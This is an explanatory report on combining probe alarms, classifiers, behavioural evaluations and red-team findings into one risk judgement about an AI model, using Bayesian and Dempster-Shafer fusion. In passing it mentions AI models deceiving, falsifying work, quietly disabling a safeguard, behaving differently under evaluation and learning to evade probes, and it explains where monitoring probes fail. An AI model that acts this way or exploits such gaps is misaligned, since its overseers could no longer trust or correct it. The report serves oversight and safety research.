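# Combining probes, classifiers, behavioural evaluations and red-team findings into one judgement of an AI model's risk

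## The four kinds of evidence and the decision they feed

Companies that build large AI models have to judge whether a model is dangerous, both before release and for as long as it stays in use. No single measurement is enough to decide this, so they collect several imperfect kinds of evidence: readings of the model's internal state and of its exchanges with users, scores on fixed tests, alerts about unusual activity, and reports from people who tried to make it misbehave. Engineers who work with radar, sonar and flight instruments call merging such evidence sensor fusion, and they have both methods for it and a long record of what happens when it goes badly.

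In an ordinary case, a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, might raise an alarm during a long coding job even though last month's behavioural evaluations were clean and the red team, whose task was to break the model, found nothing. Someone then has to decide whether to escalate to a more demanding step, such as human review, stronger safeguards or a halted release. Sending every alarm to a person would overwhelm the reviewers, but dismissing an alarm whenever the other two results are clean would mean that nobody reads the alarms that matter. Companies make this choice less stark by adding intermediate stages. The monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes, then moves through a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation before it reaches a human response.

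### What each source measures

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each of its layers, a long list of numbers for every token. Those numbers are its activations. To build a probe, engineers run labelled harmful and harmless examples through the model, record the activations, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The plainest version, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, took as a baseline, flags a text of n tokens when

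σ( (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b ) > τ

where xⱼ is the activation list for token j, w is a set of learned weights, b is a learned constant, σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is a threshold that the engineers choose. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the bill.

The training examples can be crude. For Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, researchers asked a model with a planted defect whether it was doing something dangerous, and recorded its activations with the answer "yes" and then with the answer "no". They used the difference between the two recordings as the detector. It almost perfectly separated the coding questions that the model would answer with insecure code from those it would answer normally.

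Probes tend to fail on text unlike their training text. The baseline probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 13.69% of short cyber-attack requests, but 99.13% of requests hidden in very long prompts full of program code. The probe averages across all the tokens, so a brief harmful passage among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the result. A redesigned probe based its score on the most suspicious short stretch of text and missed only 3.03% of the requests in long prompts.

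Length is an easy problem to anticipate. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler one. It tested five deception probes and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Three scored 1.000 on familiar data, but the best score on unfamiliar data was 0.722. The honest and deceptive answers in each training pair were identical, and only the instructions to the model differed. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive more than deception itself. This weakness is not inevitable, since an older probe on a larger model scored 0.964 on the role-playing test where these five did worst.

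A text classifier reads only the text of an exchange and has no access to activations. It is often another language model with written instructions on what to look for, which makes it flexible but expensive. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every exchange with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the service. A text classifier's typical mistake is to flag harmless text because it resembles harmful text. When they used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.09% of harmless security questions, which included requests to explain how a well-known data breach had worked.

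Behavioural evaluations give the model set tasks or scenarios and score what it does. Some measure capability, such as whether a model can find a software flaw. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines safety evaluations as those that measure the propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Anthropic adds that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

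Models can behave differently in those tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in evaluations and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six models behaved worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what people usually worry about. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective changed the scores substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. An evaluation score therefore depends partly on what the model thinks is being tested, and it can overstate risk as well as understate it.

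An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm. Engineers collect a reference set of activity they trust, measure its normal range (such as the usual spread of activations or the usual order of an agent's commands), and flag whatever falls far outside it. This gives them some chance of noticing a failure that nobody had thought to label. However, the detector may flag harmless activity, such as a user writing in a rare dialect, and it will miss a harmful habit that was already present in the reference set. OpenAI pursues a similar aim with AI reviewers that read millions of conversations and diagnose what went wrong for the user. In one example, someone who had just felt an earthquake asked for the epicentre and got a confident answer based on outdated sources. These reviewers judge the harm itself, so they are closer to text classifiers than to anomaly detectors.

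Red teams deliberately look for failures. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026), written by Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli for the testing company Scale AI, advises teams to agree beforehand on what counts as a violation. It also advises scoring the request separately from the reply, because a model that refuses a legitimate request has also failed. On the paper's 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts, the leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) produced a violation 44% of the time, while the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time.

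One success by a red team proves that a model's safeguards can be broken. A report that the team found nothing is much harder to interpret, and means little without the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the chance that safeguards break within one attempt. For chemical-weapons requests it gives 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, a team that made 50 of them against the model with the 1.4% rate would find nothing about half the time (0.986 to the power of 50 is 0.49). With 200 attempts, that chance drops to 6%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real attackers learn from their failures.

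### One exchange or the whole model

Probes and text classifiers usually assess a single request, reply or stretch of an agent's work, while a release decision concerns the whole model. People call both exchanges and models "unsafe", and often confuse the two judgements without noticing. A harmful exchange may reveal more about the user than about the model, as when somebody asks for a nerve-agent recipe and the model refuses. A dangerous model may also produce millions of harmless exchanges before it produces a harmful one.

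The probe systems that Google and Anthropic have built assess individual exchanges rather than the model as a whole. A LessWrong review, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, points out that both address misuse by users but not misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developers' intentions and might even learn during training to evade a probe. For the model as a whole, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) draws on fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, for instance on whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. It also argues that testing only the final version comes too late for incidents that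 arise earlier in development.

Exchange-level alarms can still count as evidence about the model, but only after some arithmetic. Suppose that a classifier flags 0.05% of exchanges and that the model handles ten million of them. The result is 5,000 alarms. (The rate is illustrative, and on the low side: *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, which would mean 38,000 extra refusals in ten million.) Is 5,000 a lot? Nobody can say without three further quantities. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the classifier wrongly flags. Recall is the share of harmful cases that it correctly flags. The base rate is how common harmful cases are before anyone looks. With recall at 78%, the same 5,000 alarms fit very different worlds:

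| Base rate of harmful exchanges | Harmful exchanges in ten million | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 78 | 4,922 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 780 | 4,220 | 15.6% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 4,000 | 3,120 | 1,880 | 62.4% |

Reviewers can estimate how many of the 5,000 alarms are real by reading a random sample. If 4 out of 200 are real, the best estimate is 2%, or 100 of the 5,000, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 250. This count measures how often users attempted harm, so reviewers must still check how often the model complied. They may learn less about the model from a thousand refused requests than from a single case in which it quietly disabled a safeguard.

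Recall is harder to measure than the share of alarms that are correct, because it requires finding the harmful cases that nobody flagged. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system in which Anthropic's Claude assesses the safety of each conversation it has just had. At a 1% false-positive rate, the system catches 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones. The paper measures these rates against a stronger classifier, so they exclude any harm that both systems miss.

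Lowering a probe's threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones, and a small cut in false alarms can mean many more missed cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified work had an excellent AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs when the researchers allowed it to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they allowed 1%. A service with ten million neutral turns would face 200,000 false alarms at the looser setting and 100,000 at the tighter one, which misses about four in five falsifying runs.

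When only the probe raises an alarm, its result may be correct for one coding job, while the evaluation results are correct for the tasks tested and the red team's findings are correct for the attacks it tried. How far the alarm should shift the judgement of the whole model depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an unsafe model is to trigger such an alarm than a safe one.

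### Sensor fusion and its three levels

*Reference Model of Multi-Entity Bayesian Networks for Predictive Situation Awareness* (2018) quotes a concise definition of data fusion as "combining data or information to estimate or predict entity states". The entity can be a ship, an aircraft or, in this report, an AI model. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the American military. The Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a committee that oversaw US defence research, set up a Data Fusion Group in 1985, and the group produced the well-known JDL model between 1987 and 1991. The group's chairman, Franklin White, complained in *Data Fusion Group Perspective* that "everyone thinks Fusion is Unique to their Program". *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, also traces the model to confusion in the community and a need for common terms.

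The model sorts fusion by what engineers want to estimate: signals (level 0), single objects (level 1), relationships among objects (level 2) or consequences (level 3). White's version adds a level 4 for adjusting how data is collected, which is roughly what an AI company does when it follows up an alarm with a closer look. People soon stopped using the common terms in the same way. Passmore, in *Reclassifying Fusion*, counts at least ten naming schemes still in use, and "Level 2" has a different meaning in several of them.

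A separate scheme, which Llinas and colleagues credit to a 1997 paper by Dasarathy, is more useful for AI evidence. It classifies fusion by how much each source processes its readings before they are merged, and so by whether the sources supply data, features or decisions. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), a tutorial on sensor networks, explains the steps. In data fusion, raw readings go into one pool, and a single procedure extracts the information it needs and makes the decision. A probe that takes in the activations of all layers at once, as Anthropic's does, works this way if each layer counts as a sensor. Google's probe does no pooling because it reads only a single middle layer.

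In feature fusion, each source reduces its readings to a few informative numbers, and one decision-maker receives all of them together. An AI developer would do this by training a final classifier on the scores from a probe, a text classifier and an anomaly detector. The second stage of the Anthropic system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines a probe with an external classifier that reads the whole exchange. It counts as feature fusion to the extent that it merges scores rather than final verdicts.

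In decision fusion, each source produces its own verdict, and only the verdicts are combined. The cascade of Kramár and colleagues is a sequential form of this, in which the probe classifies the clear cases alone and a language model classifies the ones in between. The manager with one alarm, one set of clean evaluations and one red team that found nothing is also doing decision fusion.

Merging evidence late loses information. *Data fusion techniques for fault diagnosis of industrial machines* (2022) rates feature fusion as generally less accurate than data fusion, because information is lost between the sensors and the point where their outputs are combined. Merging verdicts loses still more, since "alarm" doesn't show how far the score exceeded the threshold and "nothing found" doesn't show how many attempts were made. Developers judging a whole model mostly have no choice, because a red-team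 report and a list of activations have no common unit for pooling them. They can at least report the score, the error rates and the number of attempts with each verdict. The fault-diagnosis survey lists Bayesian inference and Dempster-Shafer theory among the established methods for merging at the decision level.

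## Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayesian fusion begins with the probability that a model is unsafe before anyone has looked at the evidence, and adjusts that probability once for every result. Write U for "unsafe", S for "safe" and e for a result such as a probe alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each hypothesis once the result is in (the upright bar means "given"):

P(U | e) = P(e | U) · P(U) / P(e)

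P(S | e) = P(e | S) · P(S) / P(e)

The term P(e), the overall chance of seeing the result, is awkward to work out. Dividing the first line by the second removes it:

P(U | e) / P(S | e) = [P(U) / P(S)] × [P(e | U) / P(e | S)]

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule. The left side is the posterior odds, the odds that the model is unsafe given the result. The right side is the prior odds, which come from the base rate, times the likelihood ratio. A base rate of 2% corresponds to prior odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. To turn odds back into a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds.

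A second result enters the same way, with one complication. Once the probe has raised an alarm, the right likelihood ratio for a clean evaluation compares unsafe models that have already triggered the probe with safe models that have already triggered it. Hardly anybody has figures that specific. But if the two sources are conditionally independent, the ordinary figures for each source are enough, and the ratios multiply:

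posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

A probe and an evaluation are conditionally independent if, among unsafe models alone, a probe alarm makes a failed evaluation neither more nor less likely, and the same holds among safe models alone. A good probe and a good evaluation can meet this condition and still often agree across all models, because both respond to the same defect. Two sources fail the condition if they tend to miss the same unsafe models.

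### A worked example

Suppose that 2% of models like the one under review are unsafe, meaning they would cause serious harm in their planned use unless the company strengthened its safeguards. Over a fixed trial period, the probe and the anomaly detector each raise an alarm, but the behavioural evaluation and the red team find no problems. All the numbers here are invented.

| Result | Probability if unsafe | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio | Running probability that the model is unsafe |
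|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before any evidence) | | | | 2.0% |
| Probe alarm | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 14.0% |
| Clean behavioural evaluation | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.632 | 9.3% |
| Anomaly alarm | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 20.5% |
| Red team finds nothing | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 13.9% |

The four likelihood ratios multiply to 7.9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 49 by 7.9 gives posterior odds of 0.161, or a probability of 13.9%. Applying the results in a different order would change the intermediate figures but not the final probability.

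A simple vote would be tied at two against two. The likelihood ratios break the tie because the probe alarm is much stronger evidence than any other result in the table. The other three results almost cancel out (their ratios multiply to 0.99), so the final figure is almost the same as the probe alarm alone would have given. Evidence from the same source can be strong or weak depending on the result. The clean evaluation is weak evidence of safety because 60% of unsafe models would also have passed. A failed evaluation would have had a ratio of 8, as strong as the probe alarm, because 40% of unsafe models fail and only 5% of safe ones do.

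### When to escalate

At 13.9% the model is still probably safe. Whether to escalate depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, doing nothing has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

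If a miss is 12 times as bad as a false alarm, acting on the model is justified when the odds that it is dangerous exceed 1 to 12, which is a probability of 1/13, or 7.7%. The model in the example is well above that threshold. For someone who thinks a miss is only five times as bad, the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%, and the model falls below it. The decision changes when a miss is about 6.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

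The anomaly alarm changes the manager's decision. With only the probe alarm, the clean evaluation and the red team's report, as in the coding job described earlier, the manager would arrive at a probability of 6.1% and would not escalate.

The base rate matters at least as much as any of the evidence:

| Base rate of unsafe models | Probability after the four results | Escalate above 7.7%? |
|---|---|---|
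| 0.1% | 0.8% | No |
| 0.5% | 3.8% | No |
| 1% | 7.4% | No |
| 2% | 13.9% | Yes |
| 5% | 29.4% | Yes |
| 10% | 46.7% | Yes |

The decision changes at a base rate of about 1.04%. Two reviewers could agree on every test result and error rate and still disagree about the model, because one thinks one model in 200 is unsafe and the other one in 20. It helps if testers report the combined ratio of 7.9 separately from the 13.9%, so that readers can apply their own base rate.

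### From radar stations to weighted verdicts

The likelihood ratio is also the best summary of the evidence for someone who refuses to name a base rate. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that, among tests whose false-positive rate does not exceed a chosen limit, the one with the highest recall raises an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the false-positive rate equals the limit.

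The proof shows which combinations of results should raise an alarm when the false-positive rate has a fixed limit. Raising an alarm on a combination adds its probability under "safe" to the false-positive rate and its probability under "unsafe" to recall. The likelihood ratio is the second probability divided by the first, so the test gets the most recall within the limit by adding combinations in order of likelihood ratio, starting with the highest. If adding the next combination would exceed the limit, the test raises the alarm on it only some of the time, at random.

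The four sources in the example can produce 16 combinations. The combination in which all four raise an alarm ranks highest, with a likelihood ratio of 400. Escalating every combination that ranks at least as high as the one in the example, including another that ties with it, gives a false-positive rate of 4.1% and catches 70% of unsafe models. A developer who would tolerate a rate of only 1% would need a higher cutoff, would catch about 45% of unsafe models, and would not escalate this case. The lemma therefore doesn't need a base rate, but somebody still has to choose the maximum false-positive rate, and that choice determines which cases are escalated.

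The classical theory of Neyman and Pearson assumes a single observer who holds all the data. *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007) traces 1980s research on distributed detection to radar networks, where moving data between stations was expensive, so each station had to reach its own decision. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) extended the classical theory to this setting.

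Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, consider two stations that watch the same patch of sky, where the loss depends on the pair of decisions. (Two misses might be far more than twice as bad as one.) If the observations are conditionally independent, each station should still compare its own likelihood ratio with a threshold. But the best threshold for one station depends on the other's rule, so the designer has to solve for both at once, and the equations may have several solutions, not all of them good. Even two identical stations sometimes do better with different thresholds, though the advantage disappears in large networks. Similarly, an AI developer that tunes its probe to a fixed false-positive rate, without looking at what the text classifier already catches, will probably choose the wrong threshold for the pair.

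Tenney and Sandell left open how a central office should merge the verdicts it received. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, filled that gap. They took the detectors as given, each with its known error rates, and applied the likelihood-ratio test to the verdicts themselves. An alarm from source i contributes a factor of recall divided by false-positive rate, and silence contributes (1 − recall) divided by (1 − false-positive rate). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, as *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) derives line by line. The office escalates when

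log(prior odds) + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ > log(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where

wᵢ = log(recallᵢ / false-positive rateᵢ) if source i raises an alarm

wᵢ = log((1 − recallᵢ) / (1 − false-positive rateᵢ)) if it does not

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule with the cost threshold added. A source that raises alarms equally often for safe and unsafe models gets a weight of zero. In the example, the weights, in natural logarithms, are 2.08 for the probe alarm, −0.46 for the clean evaluation, 0.92 for the anomaly alarm and −0.47 for the red team finding nothing. They add up to 2.07. The prior contributes −3.89, which brings the total to −1.83. This is above the threshold of −2.48, so the office escalates. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) uses the same rule to combine several detectors of sepsis in newborn babies.

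Engineers also use cruder rules, and *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* lists several of them, including the majority vote and "at least k alarms out of n". Counting loses nothing when all the sources have the same error rates, because the weighted sum then reduces to a count. With unequal sources it can lose a good deal. Under the invented figures, with a false alarm as the unit of cost, 1,000 models of which 20 are unsafe would give these totals:

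| Rule for escalating | Unsafe models escalated | Safe models escalated | Cost per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 240 |
| Probe alarm alone | 80% | 10.0% | 146 |
| At least two alarms out of four | 77% | 9.0% | 143 |
| At least three alarms out of four | 38% | 0.7% | 156 |
| Weighted sum | 70% | 4.1% | 112 |

Adding three sources to the probe and counting alarms barely reduces the total loss from missed unsafe models and wasted effort on safe ones. Weighting the sources instead reduces that loss by almost a quarter. The weighted method catches fewer unsafe models than the probe alone, but it wastes far less effort on safe ones.

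*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) analyses such fusion when the office fixes a false-positive rate and has no base rate. Two equally good sources that report only yes or no are no better together than either one alone, because the best available rule when they disagree is to toss a coin. With three or more, recall rises at the same false-positive rate. The paper gives an example with four sensors, each with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If the office raises an alarm when at least two of them report yes, recall rises to 99.95% and the false-positive rate falls to 1.4%.

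If the office had received the raw readings from the same four sensors, it could have had a false-positive rate of 0.1% with slightly higher recall. Reducing the readings to verdicts therefore multiplied the false alarms by 14. Thomopoulos and colleagues found that performance comes close to that of the raw data when each sensor also sends a few extra bits indicating its confidence.

All of these results assume conditional independence. Viswanathan and Varshney report that without it, the best rule for each sensor is no longer a simple threshold on its own likelihood ratio, and the general problem is intractable. Merging fixed verdicts is easier, and *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the Chair-Varshney rule to sources with correlated errors. But the extended rule requires the correlation for every pair, triple and larger group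 of sources. With four sources, that is 11 coefficients for unsafe models and another 11 for safe ones. Few developers could estimate even the pairwise correlations. If the probe and the anomaly detector tend to err together because both read activations, 13.9% is probably too high.

### Where the probabilities would come from

*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) states that the Chair-Varshney rule requires the performance of each sensor, the prior probabilities and the costs. The company can choose its own costs, but it has to estimate sensor performance and the priors, and for AI models those estimates are poor.

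False-positive rates are easier to estimate than recall, because a developer can run a probe on many models that it has good reason to think safe. Estimating recall requires unsafe models, and very few have been confirmed. If a company had ten and its probe raised an alarm on eight, the estimate would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%. Across that interval, the final probability in the example ranges from roughly 8% to 16%, which happens to stay above the threshold. An error in the false-positive rate could matter more. If the rate were 20% instead of 10%, the probe's likelihood ratio would drop to 4 and the final probability to 7.5%, which would change the decision.

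Sensor engineers have faced a milder version of this problem. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that recall and false-positive rates are often unavailable, and estimates them by counting how often each detector agrees with the combined verdict of all the others. This is clever, but it has a weakness when applied to AI. If one source detects a new kind of failure that all the others miss, the method counts a false alarm and lowers the weight of the only source that caught the failure.

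It may not even be clear which models count as unsafe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. The concern is strategic deception, in which a model acts in order to create a false belief, but much of what researchers collect could be something simpler. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to deceive. A model told to play a dishonest character may just be following instructions. In other cases the prompt seems to change what the model takes to be true, so a statement labelled as a lie appears to be sincere. A recall of 80% on such examples might therefore measure how well the detector catches reflexes and role-play, rather than strategic deception.

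The usual substitute is to build unsafe models on purpose, which researchers call model organisms. They train a model to have a particular flaw and then check whether a tool can find it. The researchers know which flaw they tried to train in, but Smith and colleagues point out that the model's motives and beliefs remain as hard to establish as before. It is also doubtful whether a planted flaw looks like one that arises by itself.

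Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily it can be found. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks (false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations). They trained in each quirk by seven methods, adjusting the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirk from the models' internals. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right answer 41.1% of the time for models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time for models that had picked up the quirk by imitating another model's replies. Mixing the quirk into a model's ordinary training,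 which is probably closer to how real flaws arise, also tended to make it harder to find.

These figures are for an activation oracle, so they do not carry over directly to a probe. But if the probe's recall fell in the same proportion on a natural flaw, from 80% to about 32%, the probability in the example would drop to 6.1% and the company would not escalate.

Deliberately built models may not always be too easy a test, so developers may not be able to mark down every measured recall by a standard amount. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports that planting a flaw often damages the rest of the model. In one published collection, the models' written reasoning scored less than half as high for naturalness as the original model's. Two models from the collection of Szablewski and colleagues both showed their quirk in 71% of cases, but one of them answered ordinary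 questions by repeating itself. Across 19 models from that collection, the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely next words, worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damage to a model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, while the artificially planted flaw can make it look better. Both papers used models with about one or two billion parameters, far smaller than the ones whose release is in question.

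The base rate is the least reliable number in the calculation. A developer has released perhaps a few dozen models, each unlike the one before, so there are hardly any similar models from which to calculate a figure such as 2%. Most reviewers who give one are recording an opinion. It is more honest to use a range. For example, a base rate of 0.5% to 5% gives a result of 3.8% to 29.4%. Dempster-Shafer theory, the main alternative to Bayes' rule, lets reviewers leave part of a source's support unassigned to any one conclusion.

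### What a red team's silence is worth

If a test finds no failures in n random trials, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows because a model that fails at random in a share p of cases has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n trials in a row, and setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. Three hundred clean trials therefore put the rate below 1%, but it takes 30,000 to put it below 1 in 10,000. A model that failed at exactly 1 in 10,000 would still fail 1,000 times in ten million exchanges.

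The rule holds if the tester draws the trials independently and at random from the situations that matter, and if the model stays the same throughout. A behavioural evaluation that samples its tasks from real use can come fairly close to this. Red teams don't try to sample this way. Their members read each refusal and adjust the next attempt, so 50 variations on one trick may provide little more evidence than a single trial. In that respect, 3/n is too optimistic. They also concentrate on requests that they expect to cause trouble, so finding no failures is more reassuring about ordinary users than finding none with the same number of random prompts. The formula does not cover an attacker who has more time or a trick the team never thought of. If developers patch the model during the exercise, attempts on the old version also provide little evidence about the new one.

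It is better to ask, as Bayes' rule requires, how often this team, with this much time and access, would find nothing in an unsafe model. The example assumes 50%. It also assumes that the team would find nothing in only 80% of safe models, since a determined team can usually extract some embarrassing reply. The 50% figure is close to the earlier result for 50 independent attempts. Such figures are best treated as lower limits on the chance of finding nothing in an unsafe model, because they assume that the team is trying the right kind of attack.

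When a red team finds nothing, the effect on the final probability depends heavily on the share of unsafe models the team would miss. If a skilled team would miss only 10%, this result has a likelihood ratio of 0.125 and lowers the probability in the example from 20.5% to 3.1%, well under the threshold. A hurried team that would miss 80% would hand in the same report, but the team would be equally likely to find nothing in a safe model or an unsafe one, so the probability would stay at 20.5%.

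## Combining the evidence with Dempster-Shafer theory

Dempster-Shafer theory lets reviewers combine test results without first naming a base rate. In *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, Dempster (1967) supplied the mathematics, including a rule for combining sources of information. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls turning this into a general theory of evidence in his 1976 book. He wanted to keep the word "probability" for objective chances, so he renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief". Few people outside statistics and philosophy noticed the theory until 1981, when researchers recommended it in three papers at an AI conference. In *Introduction to belief functions*, Pichon (2025) lists information fusion, risk analysis and defence among the theory's current uses.

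### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a list of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. For the model under review, the hypotheses are U (unsafe) and S (safe). A mass function m divides a total support of 1 among the non-empty sets of these hypotheses: {U}, {S} and {U, S}. Mass on {U, S} amounts to "cannot tell", because "unsafe or safe" is always true.

Two quantities follow for any set of hypotheses A:

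Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that lies inside A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps A = 1 − Bel(not A)

The belief in A, Bel, is the support that implies A. The plausibility of A, Pl, is the support that does not contradict A. With only two hypotheses, the belief that the model is unsafe is the mass on {U}, and the plausibility is that mass plus the mass on "cannot tell".

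Suppose a reviewer responds to an anomaly alarm by assigning 0.60 to "unsafe" and 0.40 to "cannot tell". The belief in "unsafe" is 0.60, its plausibility is 1, and the belief in "safe" is zero. If the reviewer instead assigned a 60% probability to the model being unsafe, they would also have to assign a 40% probability to it being safe, even though an alarm about unusual activity is no evidence of safety.

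This freedom becomes more useful with more hypotheses. Reviewers might want to distinguish a model that attackers can exploit from one that works against its developers. An anomaly alarm could assign its 0.60 to the pair without splitting it between them, while a deception probe could support the second hypothesis alone. The list of hypotheses has to be detailed enough to reflect what the evidence shows. In Shafer's example, Sherlock Holmes cannot use a clue that points to an inside job unless his list separates insiders from outsiders.

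In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer explains what the numbers mean using the example of an unreliable witness. Betty tells him that a tree has fallen on his car, and in his experience witnesses like her are reliable 90% of the time. If she is reliable, a tree fell, but if she is not, her statement isn't evidence either way. He therefore assigns 0.90 to "a tree fell", 0.10 to "cannot tell", and nothing to "no tree fell". For more complicated evidence, he imagines a message in a randomly chosen code. Decoding the message with each possible code gives a different set of hypotheses, and that set receives the code's probability as its mass.

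### Dempster's rule

To combine two mass functions, multiply every mass in one by every mass in the other and give each product to the hypotheses that the two sets share. Some pairs of sets share nothing. Their products add up to the conflict mass K, which the rule discards before scaling the rest back up to 1:

K = the sum of m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all pairs where B and C have no hypothesis in common

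m₁₂(A) = [the sum of m₁(B) · m₂(C) over all pairs whose common part is A] / (1 − K)

To apply this to the four invented results from the Bayesian example, we need masses instead of likelihood ratios. According to *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990), evidence that supports a hypothesis to degree p corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p) in its favour. The probe alarm has a ratio of 8, so it puts a mass of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 on "unsafe". The anomaly alarm puts 0.60 on "unsafe". The clean evaluation puts 0.368 on "safe", and the red team's failure to find anything puts 0.375 on "safe". In each case the rest goes to "cannot tell".

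The probe alarm and the clean evaluation produce four products:

| | Evaluation supports "safe" (0.368) | Evaluation cannot tell (0.632) |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe supports "unsafe" (0.875)** | Contradiction: 0.322 | Unsafe: 0.553 |
| **Probe cannot tell (0.125)** | Safe: 0.046 | Cannot tell: 0.079 |

Treating the two sources as witnesses explains the division. They contradict each other, so they cannot both be reliable, and that possibility drops out. The other three keep their proportions and grow to fill the gap, exactly as in ordinary conditional probability. Dividing each by 0.678 gives 0.816 for "unsafe", 0.068 for "safe" and 0.117 for "cannot tell". (When K is close to 1, the division can inflate a tiny remainder into near-certainty, as Lotfi Zadeh showed with two disagreeing doctors.)

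The other two results enter in the same way:

| Result added | Unsafe | Safe | Cannot tell | Belief and plausibility of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alarm | 0.875 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 to 1 |
| Clean behavioural evaluation | 0.816 | 0.068 | 0.117 | 0.816 to 0.932 |
| Anomaly alarm | 0.923 | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.923 to 0.972 |
| Red team finds nothing | 0.882 | 0.071 | 0.046 | 0.882 to 0.929 |

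The order of combination doesn't affect the result, so it is quicker to combine the two alarms, combine the two clean results, and then combine the pairs, which also gives the total conflict, K. The two alarms together leave 0.125 × 0.40 = 0.05 uncommitted and put 0.95 on "unsafe". The two clean results leave 0.632 × 0.625 = 0.395 uncommitted and put 0.605 on "safe". Multiplying 0.95 by 0.605 gives K = 0.575. More than half of the combined support was contradictory, but the final interval, from 0.88 to 0.93, looks as if the sources broadly agreed. Pearl warns that the width of the interval measures neither conflict nor ignorance, which is a good reason to report K beside it.

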